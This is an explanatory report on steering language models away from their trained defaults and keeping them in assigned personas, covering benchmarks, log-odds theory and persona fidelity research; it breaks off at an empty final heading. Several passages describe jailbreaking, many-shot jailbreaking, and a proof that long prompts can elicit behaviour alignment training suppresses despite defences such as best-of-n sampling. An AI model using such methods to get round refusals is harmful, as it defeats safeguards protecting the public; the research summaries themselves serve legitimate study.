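# Steering large language models away from their training, and keeping them in an assigned persona

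## What does it mean to steer a language model away from its training?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Its training gives it default ways of answering, and steering it means deliberately moving its behaviour away from those defaults, usually with a written instruction. Many instructions work immediately. For example, a model asked for a shorter answer generally gives one. Other instructions change the model's behaviour less than their wording would suggest. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model told to play a six-year-old child. When asked for the melting point of iron, it replies, "It's 1,538 degrees Celsius", a correct figure that hardly any six-year-old would know.

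Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this illustrative exchange in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* They gave seven models, all in versions from 2024, a standard set of school maths word problems and told each to answer as a middle-school pupil who does badly at maths. The prompt explicitly asked for realistic mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in part, with its share of correct answers falling from 99.0% to 74.0%. GPT-4-turbo fell from 96.6% to 92.0%, and OpenAI's o1 stayed at 99.0%. An instruction can change how a model reasons without changing its answer. When o1 played a weak pupil, its reasoning differed clearly from its reasoning as a strong one (2.7 on a scale where 3 is the strongest contrast), but it still reached the right number.

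### How a model arrives at an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After "So long and thanks for", its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next word. In practice, the program works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.

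Inside the model, each candidate token first receives a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the sum of all such results, so that the probabilities add up to one. When one divides the probability of token a by that of token b, the sum cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is simply the difference between the two logits z:

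ln [p(a) / p(b)] = z(a) − z(b)

This quantity is the log odds of a against b. For "all" against "the", it is ln(0.44/0.33), or about 0.29. The same measure works for whole answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

Log odds show why some defaults are so hard to shift. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and an instruction lowers the log odds of the usual one by 2. If that answer started with a probability of 50%, it falls to 12%, but if it started at 99.9%, it falls only to 99.3%. A user who tries the prompt a few times is unlikely to notice the second change. The instruction would have to lower the log odds by about 6.9 to bring the probability from 99.9% down to 50%.

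### Where the defaults come from

Training sets the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers inside the network that determine the logits. It has two main phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, was pretrained on over 15 trillion tokens. Prediction on that scale teaches a model far more than grammar. A model that learns to complete "The square root of 4 is" has learned some arithmetic. Models can also learn unwanted associations. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The professor said that", where repeated examples can teach a model to associate professors with the word "he".

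Pretraining alone yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that to do this well, a base model must be able to simulate real people and fictional characters, with their various aims and ways of writing. In this report, a persona is any described character, person or type of person whose answers a user asks the model to give.

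Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) briefly defines the usual steps, each of which builds on the one before. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on pairs of prompts and good responses. Preference learning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own responses and makes those that earn a high reward more probable. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a fixed rule that checks, for instance, whether a sum is correct. The openly documented *Olmo 3* (2025) went through all three steps after multi-stage pretraining. The result of post-training is a default persona, the helpful assistant, to which models tend to return. Marks and his co-authors regard this persona as one more simulated character.

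A user of the finished model works only with prompts. The system prompt comes before the conversation and sets out the model's role and rules, and the user prompt is what the person then types. The model processes both as one continuous context. If the system prompt contains an instruction to be concise and the user asks for the capital of France, the model predicts the continuation of both together. As Jurafsky and Martin stress in their chapter on prompting, prompts change only the context and the network's temporary internal states, called activations, and leave the weights unchanged. A persona prompt therefore has to work through what the model has already learned in training.

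A language model's training prior is what it tends to output because of its training, without instructions to do otherwise. In experiments, researchers use the model's baseline behaviour, its answers to the same questions without steering, as a proxy for this prior. Steerability is how far a given method can move the behaviour from that baseline in a chosen direction. When the target is a persona, persona adherence is how well the answers fit it.

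### Data and method

Some defaults reflect patterns in the training data. A model completes a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* with "Charles" and then "Darwin" because many question lists and other web pages pair the book with that name. The same applies to opinions. If most text about a group shows its members holding one view, a model asked to speak as a member will tend towards that view. A prompt that describes a member with the opposite view gives the model an incongruous persona, which is a character whose traits rarely occur together in survey data.

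Other defaults are habits that the training method instils. Developers reward helpful and correct answers, reward refusals of harmful requests, and often favour tidy formatting, so the model does these things even when nobody asks. The division between data and method is not perfectly clean, since post-training also uses data and plenty of pretraining text is helpful and tidy. The distinction is still useful because the two sources need different fixes. A developer can revise what post-training rewards without changing the association between iron and 1,538, and adding more text by people with minority opinions would not change a habit of helpfulness.

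A single failure can have both causes. Reference works give one number for the melting point of iron, and post-training rewards the model for stating it. The literature on simulated pupils calls the general problem the competence paradox. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) attribute it both to a model's inability to "unknow" a method it has learned and to training that makes models broadly capable and quick to correct themselves. *StudentSim* (2026) likewise says that reasoning habits from pretraining and habits of helpfulness together override the description of a weak learner.

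Dong and colleagues mainly emphasize post-training, and one comparison in their results gives them some support. They used ordinary prompting to tell two models of 32 billion parameters to act as strong or weak students on school mathematics problems. As strong students, Qwen-2.5-32B answered 95.0% of the problems correctly and Olmo-3.1-32B answered 89.0%. As weak students, Qwen still answered 94.5% correctly, while Olmo answered only 19.0%. Both models knew enough to solve most of the problems, so knowledge alone cannot explain the difference. But the comparison does not establish that post-training is the cause, because the models' pretraining data also differ.

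### Four means of steering

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sorts steering methods by where they act. Prompting changes the text that enters the model. Control of decoding changes how the model's logits are turned into tokens. For example, contrastive decoding, the method introduced with the iron example, chooses each token by amplifying the difference between the model's predictions under two prompts. Activation steering adds a direction, called a steering vector, to the model's internal states while it writes. Further training changes the model's weights, so its effects last beyond the conversation.

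Successful steering requires more than moving a model's output away from the baseline, whatever the method. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts steering as successful when the output expresses the target better and also remains fluent and responsive to the request. Without the requirement to stay fluent and responsive, a model assigned the persona of a struggling pupil would count as successfully steered even if it answered every question with gibberish.

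### Why steering fails

Sometimes a model cannot produce the behaviour a user wants. For example, a model that has seen almost nothing of a dialect will not write it well under any prompt. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) separates this from the case in which the model could produce what the user wants but the user fails to elicit it. The paper splits the user's total shortfall into two parts: the gap between the best conceivable output and the best the model can produce, and the gap between the best the model can produce and what the user actually gets. Only the second gap is a failure of steering. A related notion is the reachable set, the outputs that some permitted input can produce from a given starting point.

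The weak-pupil experiment shows how easily one can mistake an inadequate prompt for a model's inability. After the first prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still answered 74.0% of questions correctly. Senthil Kumar and colleagues then asked it to reflect on whether its response fitted the persona and to revise it. The figure dropped to 27.0%, so the model had been able to fail convincingly all along. The same request changed nothing for o1, which leaves open whether o1 could not produce wrong answers or the experiment never used the right prompt.

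A different obstacle arises when developers have trained the model to refuse a request. The model should refuse a user who assigns it the persona of a chemist and asks for a nerve agent recipe, so low persona adherence on such a request is evidence that a safeguard has worked. Senthil Kumar and colleagues distinguish their own task from "jailbreaking", the attempt to get round a model's restrictions, because a wrong answer to a school problem harms nobody and no developer set out to prevent it.

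A model may also begin as asked and then slip back. This can happen within one answer, and o1's altered reasoning followed by a correct result may be an example. Persona drift is a gradual movement away from the starting persona over a conversation. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) examined 130 practice lessons in which teachers taught simulated primary-school pupils, each with a fixed profile of knowledge and misconceptions. They chose lessons in which the simulated pupil broke its profile at least once, most often by showing knowledge it should not have had. They then gave models some of the questions that had provoked such lapses, either alone or after the conversation that had led up to them. With GPT-5.3-chat, the model used in the original lessons, the lapse on a subtraction question recurred in 61.7% of trials when the question was asked alone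 and in 88.3% when it followed the original conversation. In a science lesson, the figures were 21.6% and 37.3%.

These rates measure how often a known failure returns, so they are weak evidence of how often simulated pupils fail overall. They do show that models released after 2024 still have this difficulty. More capable models generally lapsed less, but GPT-5.5 lapsed more often in the conversational trials when the experimenters set it to reason at greater length. The experiment does not establish why conversation increases lapses, but the study suggests that a teacher's questions may work against the instruction to keep a misconception.

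### Who wants steerable models, and who limits them

Much of the demand for this kind of steering comes from education. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) mention that a system that can reproduce pupils' errors could be used to give trainee teachers practice and to provide immediate feedback in class. Yuan and colleagues note that trainees have few hours with real classes and cannot count on meeting the full range of pupils there. A simulated class also poses no risk to children. But the simulated pupils' errors have to be believable, and so does the rest of their character. In one study cited in *StudentSim*, instructors found simulated students emotionally flat, too attentive and too sophisticated in their language.

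Novelists and game designers need characters who are ignorant or unpleasant. Survey researchers would like to test questions on simulated respondents, which is useful only if the respondents disagree with one another roughly as people do. Anyone who consults a model on a contested question may want to hear several positions argued well. Businesses often need a model that keeps to a narrow task. Dong and colleagues describe a medical assistant that was told to refuse unrelated questions but explained quantum mechanics anyway.

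Developers have reasons not to let a prompt override everything. A model that would play any character on request would also play one that helps with fraud or weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure of one does limited damage. A model's trained resistance to certain instructions is one of those safeguards. But the same phase of training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests also leads it to give the melting point of iron while playing a six-year-old. Dong and colleagues want to make it easier to override that kind of lapse in character, but they concede that their method could also help someone bypass refusals, and they recommend content filters and access controls for any public use of it.

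## How is steerability measured?

Developers need to know how far prompts currently move a model before they can decide which defaults a prompt should be able to override. This means measuring the model before and after steering, on the same scale. Some researchers build the scale from yes/no questions about the model's character, while others compute properties of the text it writes. A failure that is obvious on one scale may not show up on another.

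### A benchmark of yes/no questions

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for personas, built from short statements released by the AI developer Anthropic. Each statement is labelled as pointing towards or away from one trait, such as conscientiousness. A separate model gave each statement a confidence score between 0.5 and 1, which estimates how likely the label is to be right. The benchmark covers 32 traits. For each direction of each trait, it sets aside 100 statements for steering and another 200 for testing, so no test statement also appears in the model's prompt.

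The system prompt begins "You abide by the following principles:" and lists k steering statements, all expressing the same direction of the same trait. One for conscientiousness is "It's important to do a thorough job in your work." The user prompt then presents a test statement about the same trait and asks whether the model would say it. A model steered towards conscientiousness should answer no to a statement about taking a haphazard approach to tasks. Half of the test statements express each direction of the trait, so a model that says yes to all of them scores in the middle of the scale.

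The experimenters compute the log odds of "yes" against "no" before the model writes its answer, and record a yes if the result is zero or more. This is quick, but it discards the size of the log odds. If steering lowers the probability of a yes from 99.9% to 60%, the recorded answer stays the same, whereas a drop from 51% to 49% changes it.

The model's answers for each trait determine a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value from 0 to 1 is as the probability that the model answers in the direction of the trait. Two parameters, α and β, fix the curve, and its mean is α/(α + β). A yes to a positive statement or a no to a negative one increases α, and the opposite answers increase β. Each answer adds 2(c − 0.5), where c is the statement's confidence score. A statement with a confidence of 0.95 adds 0.9, and one with a confidence of 0.5, which is no better than chance,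 adds nothing. Miehling and colleagues call the resulting curve the model's profile, and the curve for the unsteered model its base profile.

### The steerability index

To compare two profiles, the benchmark uses the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. If each distribution sits at a single point, W is simply the gap between the points. The steerability index for the positive direction is

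γ⁺ = [W(p, p̂⁺) − W(pₖ⁺, p̂⁺)] / W(p̂⁺, p̂⁻)

In this formula, p is the base profile and pₖ⁺ is the profile after steering with k positive statements. The model would have profile p̂⁺ if every answer went in the positive direction, and p̂⁻ if every answer went in the negative direction. The first distance in the numerator, which the paper calls the steering capacity, is how far the base profile is from the positive extreme, and the second is how far the steered profile is from it. Their difference is how much closer steering brought the model to that extreme. The denominator is the distance between the two extremes. The index for the negative direction, γ⁻, has the same form, but uses distances to p̂⁻ and the profile after steering with negative statements. Both indices lie between −1 and 1, and a negative value means that steering moved the model the wrong way.

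Suppose for simplicity that all profiles are points and the extremes are 0 and 1. A model starts at 0.7. Positive statements take it up to 0.85, and negative statements take it down to 0.3:

γ⁺ = (0.30 − 0.15) / 1 = 0.15

γ⁻ = (0.70 − 0.30) / 1 = 0.40

Relative to the room available, the model moved nearly as far up as down, covering half of the 0.30 of the scale above its baseline and 57% of the 0.70 below it. It seems much easier to steer down because the index doesn't adjust for this difference in room. Miehling and colleagues describe the index as steering relative to capacity, but their formula divides by the full range rather than the room left. A low index can therefore mean that the model was hard to steer or that it was already close to the target. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B had a baseline of 0.990 on the trait "politically liberal", so no prompt could have raised its positive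 index much above 0.01.

### Results for six models of 2024

Miehling and colleagues tested two models each from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. The table gives the average indices for personality traits with a single steering statement.

| Model | Index towards the trait | Index away from the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Granite 7B | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Granite 13B | 0.12 | 0.21 |
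| Phi-3 mini | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Phi-3 medium | 0.23 | 0.45 |

Every model moved further away from the traits than towards them. The paper attributes its models' limited steerability to both skewed baselines and an asymmetry in the steering itself, and its baseline figures give some idea of how much each contributes. Llama 3 8B's baselines average about 0.75 over all 32 traits, which leaves 0.25 of the scale above and 0.75 below. Its average indices over the four groups of traits that the paper summarises were 0.22 upwards and 0.56 downwards. The comparison is rough because these averages do not cover exactly the same traits, but one statement seems to have moved the model most of the available distance in both directions. Much of this model's asymmetry therefore probably comes from where it started. Granite 7B's baselines average about 0.68, so it had more room above than Llama did, yet it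 moved only 0.05 upwards and 0.16 downwards, which lack of room cannot explain.

Adding more statements usually moved a model further. The more advanced models levelled off sooner, which Miehling and colleagues think is because those models inferred the persona from fewer examples. But steering sometimes weakened as the list grew, particularly in Phi-3 medium. One suggested explanation, which the paper does not test, is that the method resembles many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of the behaviour a model should refuse. A defence against the attack might also weaken ordinary steering.

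These models are now old and small, and their scores are of historical interest. The benchmark steers and tests one trait at a time, which would still be a limitation with newer models. If a prompt that makes a model less agreeable also makes it less honest, the benchmark does not record the change in honesty.

### Requests as points in a space

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) designed the framework in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* to detect such unrequested changes. They asked models to rewrite texts and measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length before and after. These four values make each text a point in what they call goal-space. The user's request is also a point in this space, defined by the values the rewritten text should have.

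Fixed formulas supply the values, so that errors by the model do not get mixed up with errors by a judge. The technical appendix to the earlier version of the paper, *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), sets them out. Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the American school year for which a text is suitable:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

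A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a reading difficulty of about grade 10. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the formality score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. Chang and colleagues then rescaled each attribute so that the middle 95% of their 8,303 source texts ran from 0 to 1. For reading difficulty, 0 corresponds to grade 2.8 and 1 to grade 12.9.

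The steering error is the straight-line distance between the model's output ẑ and the requested point z*. The framework splits this error into two parts to distinguish between kinds of mistakes. Miscalibration is the part along the line from the source text z₀ to z*, divided by the length of the requested move. It measures how far the model undershot or overshot. Orthogonality is the part at right angles to that line, divided by the length of the move the model made. It measures side effects. The ideal value for both is 0.

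For example, a user might want to raise a text's reading difficulty from 0.3 to 0.7 (from about grade 6 to grade 10) while keeping its formality at 0.4. The model returns a text with a reading difficulty of exactly 0.7, but its formality has also risen to 0.7. Miscalibration is 0 because reading difficulty changed by the requested amount. The steering error is 0.3, all from the unrequested change in formality, which measuring reading difficulty alone would miss. The total change has a length of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

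### What happened when models rewrote texts

The main test used 64 source texts from news articles, social media, novels and television synopses, with 32 requests for each. Each request asked for changes to three of the four attributes, chosen at random. The prompts said "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and the scoring grouped results into matching bands so that a model was not penalized for the vagueness of these words. Random selection also ensured that the test included unusual combinations. People often ask for a text to be longer and more formal but seldom shorter and more formal, so a test drawn from real conversations would contain few requests of the second kind.

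Larger models were better at making changes of the requested size, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects, measured as orthogonality, hardly improved. Llama 3.3 70B did best in its family, with a median orthogonality of 0.718. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for outputs placed at random in goal-space. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, the newest of them from the first half of 2025.

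When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal too. It also had more trouble with requests that moved the two attributes in opposite directions (a median steering error of 0.535) than with requests that moved them in the same direction (0.404). Difficult prose is often formal, and a model that had learned this association from its training text would make this mistake, but the experiment does not trace the error to the training data. A text that is hard to read but casual is somewhat like an incongruous persona, since both combine traits that don't usually go together.

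Orthogonality stayed high under all the prompts tested, even when the model was told to change nothing else. Repeated attempts helped more. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write four versions and kept the one with the lowest steering error, the median error fell to 0.404, lower than any of the models achieved in a single attempt, including GPT-4.1 at 0.429. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites but rarely did, so this part of the shortfall is a failure of steering in Vafa and colleagues' sense.

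Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on a simpler version of the task, with two attributes and requests to change only one of them. The results show why neither miscalibration nor orthogonality is a reliable measure by itself. Before training, the model copied the source text unchanged for 135 of 1,024 requests, which avoids side effects but doesn't make the requested change. When the training rewarded only low orthogonality, mean orthogonality fell from 0.147 to 0.025, but miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463, meaning that the model missed by more than the distance it should have moved, on average. Rewarding low total error reduced the mean steering error from 0.300 to 0.119, while orthogonality ended at 0.160, slightly worse than before training.

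### Side effects in personas

Personas also have side effects that can mislead researchers who use models to simulate people. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models that a user liked or disliked risk, then asked whether the user would choose a vivid orange phone case or a muted grey one. Changing the user's attitude to risk changed the choice of colour. If the prompt doesn't mention colour, the model is guessing from association and breaks no instruction. Ren and colleagues therefore added a sentence to the persona that either gave the user a firm colour preference or said that the user had none.

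Five open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters answered questions about 477 artificial decision situations, which included a second pair of unrelated attributes. A choice counted as shifted if reversing the user's attitude to risk changed the probabilities of the two options by more than 0.15. At most 3.6% of situations showed a shift when the prompt stated a firm preference, but between 37.7% and 76.3% did, depending on the model, when it explicitly stated no preference. The test required only that the user's attitude to risk make no difference, not that a neutral user pick each colour half the time.

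A standard check would have missed this, because the models' output correctly stated that the user had no colour preference, but their choices still shifted. In simulated investment decisions, colour labels on the funds' brochures changed the estimated effect of risk preference by 25.5 percentage points. An economist running that simulation would have attributed the effect to attitudes about risk, even though it depended partly on the brochures' colours.

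### Answers to questions and behaviour in free text

People mostly use personas to shape what a model writes, and Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no answers may be a poor guide to free text. In one of their examples, they openly asked the unsteered Llama 3 8B whether it often starts arguments, and it replied that it was a digital assistant with no personal interactions. Yet its answers to the yes/no questions gave it a high agreeableness score of 0.978. Steering did carry over to free text in this example, since the model said it loved to stir up debates after being given one statement about ignoring other people's needs. But a few sample responses cannot establish how often the two formats agree.

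*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak et al., 2025) compared multiple-choice and free-text tests by steering models towards emotions such as joy and anger. When prompted with an emotion, Llama 3.1 8B picked it from a list every time, but GPT-4o recognised it in only 75% to 87% of the texts the model wrote freely, such as descriptions of an invented memory. Activation steering could produce the opposite pattern. With one steering vector, 72.7% of the free texts expressed the assigned emotion and the writing stayed fluent, but the model chose that emotion from the list only 1.7% of the time. The multiple-choice results alone would have suggested that the vector had almost no effect.

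Other work on activation steering has found similar results. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) averaged the probability that the model gave to the target answer, which keeps information that a yes-or-no score loses. He chose the steering strengths on one set of two-choice questions and tested them on another. The effects held up very well on the second set but carried over unevenly to free text. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that vectors for personality traits made little visible difference to open-ended answers. But one of its open-ended prompts was to name the primary colours, and an extravert and an introvert would presumably give the same answer. The paper acknowledges that personality may show only faintly in such tasks, or that the situation in the prompt may outweigh the vector.

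### Models as judges

Large experiments usually use another language model to score free text. Recent comparisons with human judgement are often encouraging. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for role-play correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. The human raters in *The Severance Problem* (2026) had the easier task of choosing which of two responses showed a trait more strongly. In 194 of 200 cases, they chose the response that the model judge had scored higher.

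How well a model judge agrees with a human depends heavily on what they are judging. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared a model judge with one human annotator on several tasks using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.96 on one task and 0.12 on another, where several responses were often equally acceptable. When rating dialogue on a five-point scale, the two gave the same score 64% of the time and were within one point of each other 94% of the time. Such a judge could reliably tell a failed persona from a good one but might not detect a small improvement.

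*PersonaEval* (2025) tested a more basic skill, whether a model can tell from a dialogue which character is speaking. It concluded that model judges were not yet "human enough" to evaluate role-play, but it also found that stronger reasoning helped, so this may no longer be true of current models. Model judges can disagree with formulas even about simple properties of style. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Llama 3.1 8B compared original texts with their rewrites and agreed with the formulas on 84% of comparisons for length, but only 73% for formality and 67% for variety of vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B is a weak judge by present standards, so some of the disagreement is probably due to its errors. Some may also arise because a count of nouns and pronouns is an imperfect measure of what readers mean by formal. If so, readers would not notice some of what the framework records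 as side effects.

### Responsiveness and fidelity

Even with a perfect judge, it would be unclear what a good score should mean. The steerability index reaches its maximum when every answer goes in the direction of the trait, but very few conscientious people would claim to be careful in all 200 of the ways the test statements describe. *CoMPosT* (2023) calls a simulation a caricature when it exaggerates a persona's distinctive features beyond what a relevant response to the situation requires. An exaggerated persona is easy to recognise, so a judge looking for the trait is likely to score it highly. Miehling and colleagues list caricature among the effects they did not study.

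Responsiveness, how strongly a model reacts to a persona prompt, differs from fidelity, how closely it matches the people the prompt describes. Suppose that 60% of a group's members support a policy. A model that faithfully plays many members of the group should express support about 60% of the time. A model that expresses support every time has responded more strongly to the prompt but simulates the group less accurately, which may suit a novelist but not a survey researcher.

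Measuring fidelity requires data from real people, and the results so far are modest. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how models and people choose their own goals while learning. Instructing the models to act as human participants made their behaviour hardly more human. One of the few clear changes went too far, making Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices less repetitive than people's.

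*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) gave models descriptions of real people and asked them to predict which of two options each person had preferred. The best model was right 72.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models did much better on an artificial dataset in which, for example, the description mentioned a love of the outdoors and one of the options was about hiking. The yes/no benchmark also mostly requires matching a description to a sentence that restates it, since its steering and test statements concern the same trait. The lower accuracy for real people does not show that the models ignored the descriptions, because a few facts about a person may not determine what that person prefers. When the models expressed high confidence, they were right about 80% of the time.

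## What can a prompt achieve in principle?

A steerability score covers only the prompts that the experimenters tried, so a better prompt might have worked even if the score is low. Some researchers have therefore asked, as a theoretical question, which outputs a user could get from a model with fixed weights if they could choose any prompt.

### The mixture argument

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour the model has some probability of showing, however small. They wanted to know whether training a model to be harmless can stop users from eliciting harmful behaviour, but the proof applies equally to harmless behaviour, such as playing a pupil who is bad at maths.

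The proof treats the model as a mixture. Training text comes from many sources with different habits, and one can sort these sources into those that show the target behaviour and those that don't. The probability that the model gives to a piece of text is then a weighted sum:

P(text) = w · P₁(text) + (1 − w) · P₀(text)

Here P₁ is the component that shows the behaviour, P₀ is everything else, and w is the weight of P₁ before any prompt. A prompt changes how much each component contributes to what comes next. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the target component after a prompt s are

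odds = [w / (1 − w)] × [P₁(s) / P₀(s)]

A page that opens with three wrong sums is more likely to be a weak pupil's homework than a textbook, which makes a fourth wrong sum more likely. If a sentence is three times as probable under P₁ as under P₀, it multiplies the odds of P₁ over P₀ by 3.

Suppose that every sentence of a prompt triples the odds of a behaviour. A behaviour with a weight of 1% starts at odds of 1 to 99. It needs five sentences to become more likely than not, because four multiply the odds by only 81 and five multiply them by 243. A behaviour with a weight of 0.01% starts at odds of 1 to 9,999 and needs nine sentences, which multiply the odds by 19,683.

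| Sentences in the prompt | Initial weight 1% | Initial weight 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 45.0% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 71.1% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 39.6% |
| 9 | 99.5% | 66.3% |

A behaviour made a hundred times rarer therefore takes the user only about four more sentences to elicit, because ln 100 / ln 3 is 4.2. Each sentence adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the log odds, although the probability of the rarer behaviour barely changes at first.

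The theorem itself sets a stricter target than 50%. Wolf and colleagues give each sentence a behaviour score from −1 to +1 and assume that the target component's average score never rises above some negative value γ. They call the average evidence that each sentence supplies β, so that a sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β. There is then a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

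(1/β) × [ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

With β = ln 3 and ε = 0.1, this comes to eight sentences for a weight of 1% and twelve for a weight of 0.01%, after rounding up. The rarer behaviour again takes four more sentences.

Further theorems cover some common defences, which make the required prompt longer but don't rule it out. If a developer generates n responses each time and keeps the best-behaved one, the formula gains a term of ln n / β, so with the best of nine responses, the user would need two more sentences in the example above. Under stronger assumptions, a system prompt full of good behaviour raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's replies also become part of the context. The early replies mostly come from the default component and count as evidence for it, so the user has to write enough to outweigh them.

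### What the argument needs

The weight w has to be above zero, since multiplying zero cannot bring back a behaviour that training has removed altogether. Complete removal is hard to achieve because softmax gives every token some probability, so in exact arithmetic every piece of text remains possible. But the proof also requires a component that stays distinguishable from the rest. Each further sentence drawn from it must supply at least β of evidence on average, however long the prompt already is. A component that differed from the others only in its opening line would supply no evidence after that line. If the evidence fades slowly, the prompt has to be longer than the formula indicates, and if the total evidence levels off too early, the behaviour never becomes likely.

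The target component must also keep showing the behaviour whatever the prompt contains, and real text often doesn't meet this condition. Many documents that begin with a pupil's mistakes continue with a teacher's corrections. A prompt full of wrong sums might make such documents the most probable source and still lead to a correct answer.

Finally, the proof constructs its prompt by drawing sentences from P₁, and nobody can extract P₁ from a real model. As a stand-in, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 13B chat on disagreeable statements, had it write text, and used that text to prompt the ordinary chat model. They calculated from the rate at which the two models' predictions converged that the chat model should turn disagreeable after about three sentences, and it did so after a similar number. Adding a default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

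The experiment supports the mechanism, but its numbers are harder to interpret. The estimate of β was about 20, which would mean that a single sentence multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. That estimate reflects every difference between the fine-tuned copy's writing and the original's, including style, so it probably overstates the evidence about disagreeableness alone. In a pretrained model without alignment training, the estimate was about a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that preference training may make an unwanted behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

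### A test of the log-odds model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a similar account on real models without needing to isolate a component. They asked models whether a statement was something they would say, and placed up to 128 earlier questions before it, each with the answer that a given persona would choose. The main personas were ones that models rarely adopt by default, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The experimenters also applied activation steering at various strengths. Their equation for the log odds of an answer that fits the persona is

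log odds = b + c · N^(1 − d) + a · m

The constant b is the log odds at the start, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and m is the strength of the steering vector. The other constants, a, c and d, come from fitting the equation to the data. Steering shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so it works like a change in the component's initial weight, while examples add evidence.

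If d were 0, every example would multiply the odds by the same factor, as in the table above. In practice, later examples add less than earlier ones, much as the steerability curves of Miehling and colleagues often levelled off as they added statements. Assuming a constant factor per sentence is convenient, but it underestimates how much prompting is needed, especially for rare behaviours. Suppose that d is 0.5 and that a behaviour with a weight of 1% reaches a probability of 50% after five examples. A behaviour with a weight of 0.01% needs about twice as much evidence. Because evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, that takes about twenty examples instead of nine.

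Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation's constants to results at some steering strengths, and it closely predicted the results at others. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities, averaged over five personas, was 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. The 70B model picked up the personas after only a few examples. For the three smaller models, the equation also predicted how many examples it would take for a persona's answers to become more likely than not, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Prediction was weaker for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science, where the correlation was 0.87.

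These correlations show that the equation has the right shape, but not that anyone can use it to predict the effect of a prompt on a new persona, because the held-out results came from the same personas at different steering strengths. The data were also averages over many randomly chosen sets of examples, so the fit does not show whether a particular attempt will succeed. The prompts demonstrated each persona with examples of its answers, and a system prompt that describes a persona in a sentence or two may work differently.

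The pattern did not hold under very strong steering. The probability of an answer that fitted the persona moved back towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt, which suggests that the vector had begun to disrupt the model's processing instead of shifting its odds. Steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues cannot tell whether that model represents the personas differently or their method of constructing the vectors failed.

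### The control theory of prompting

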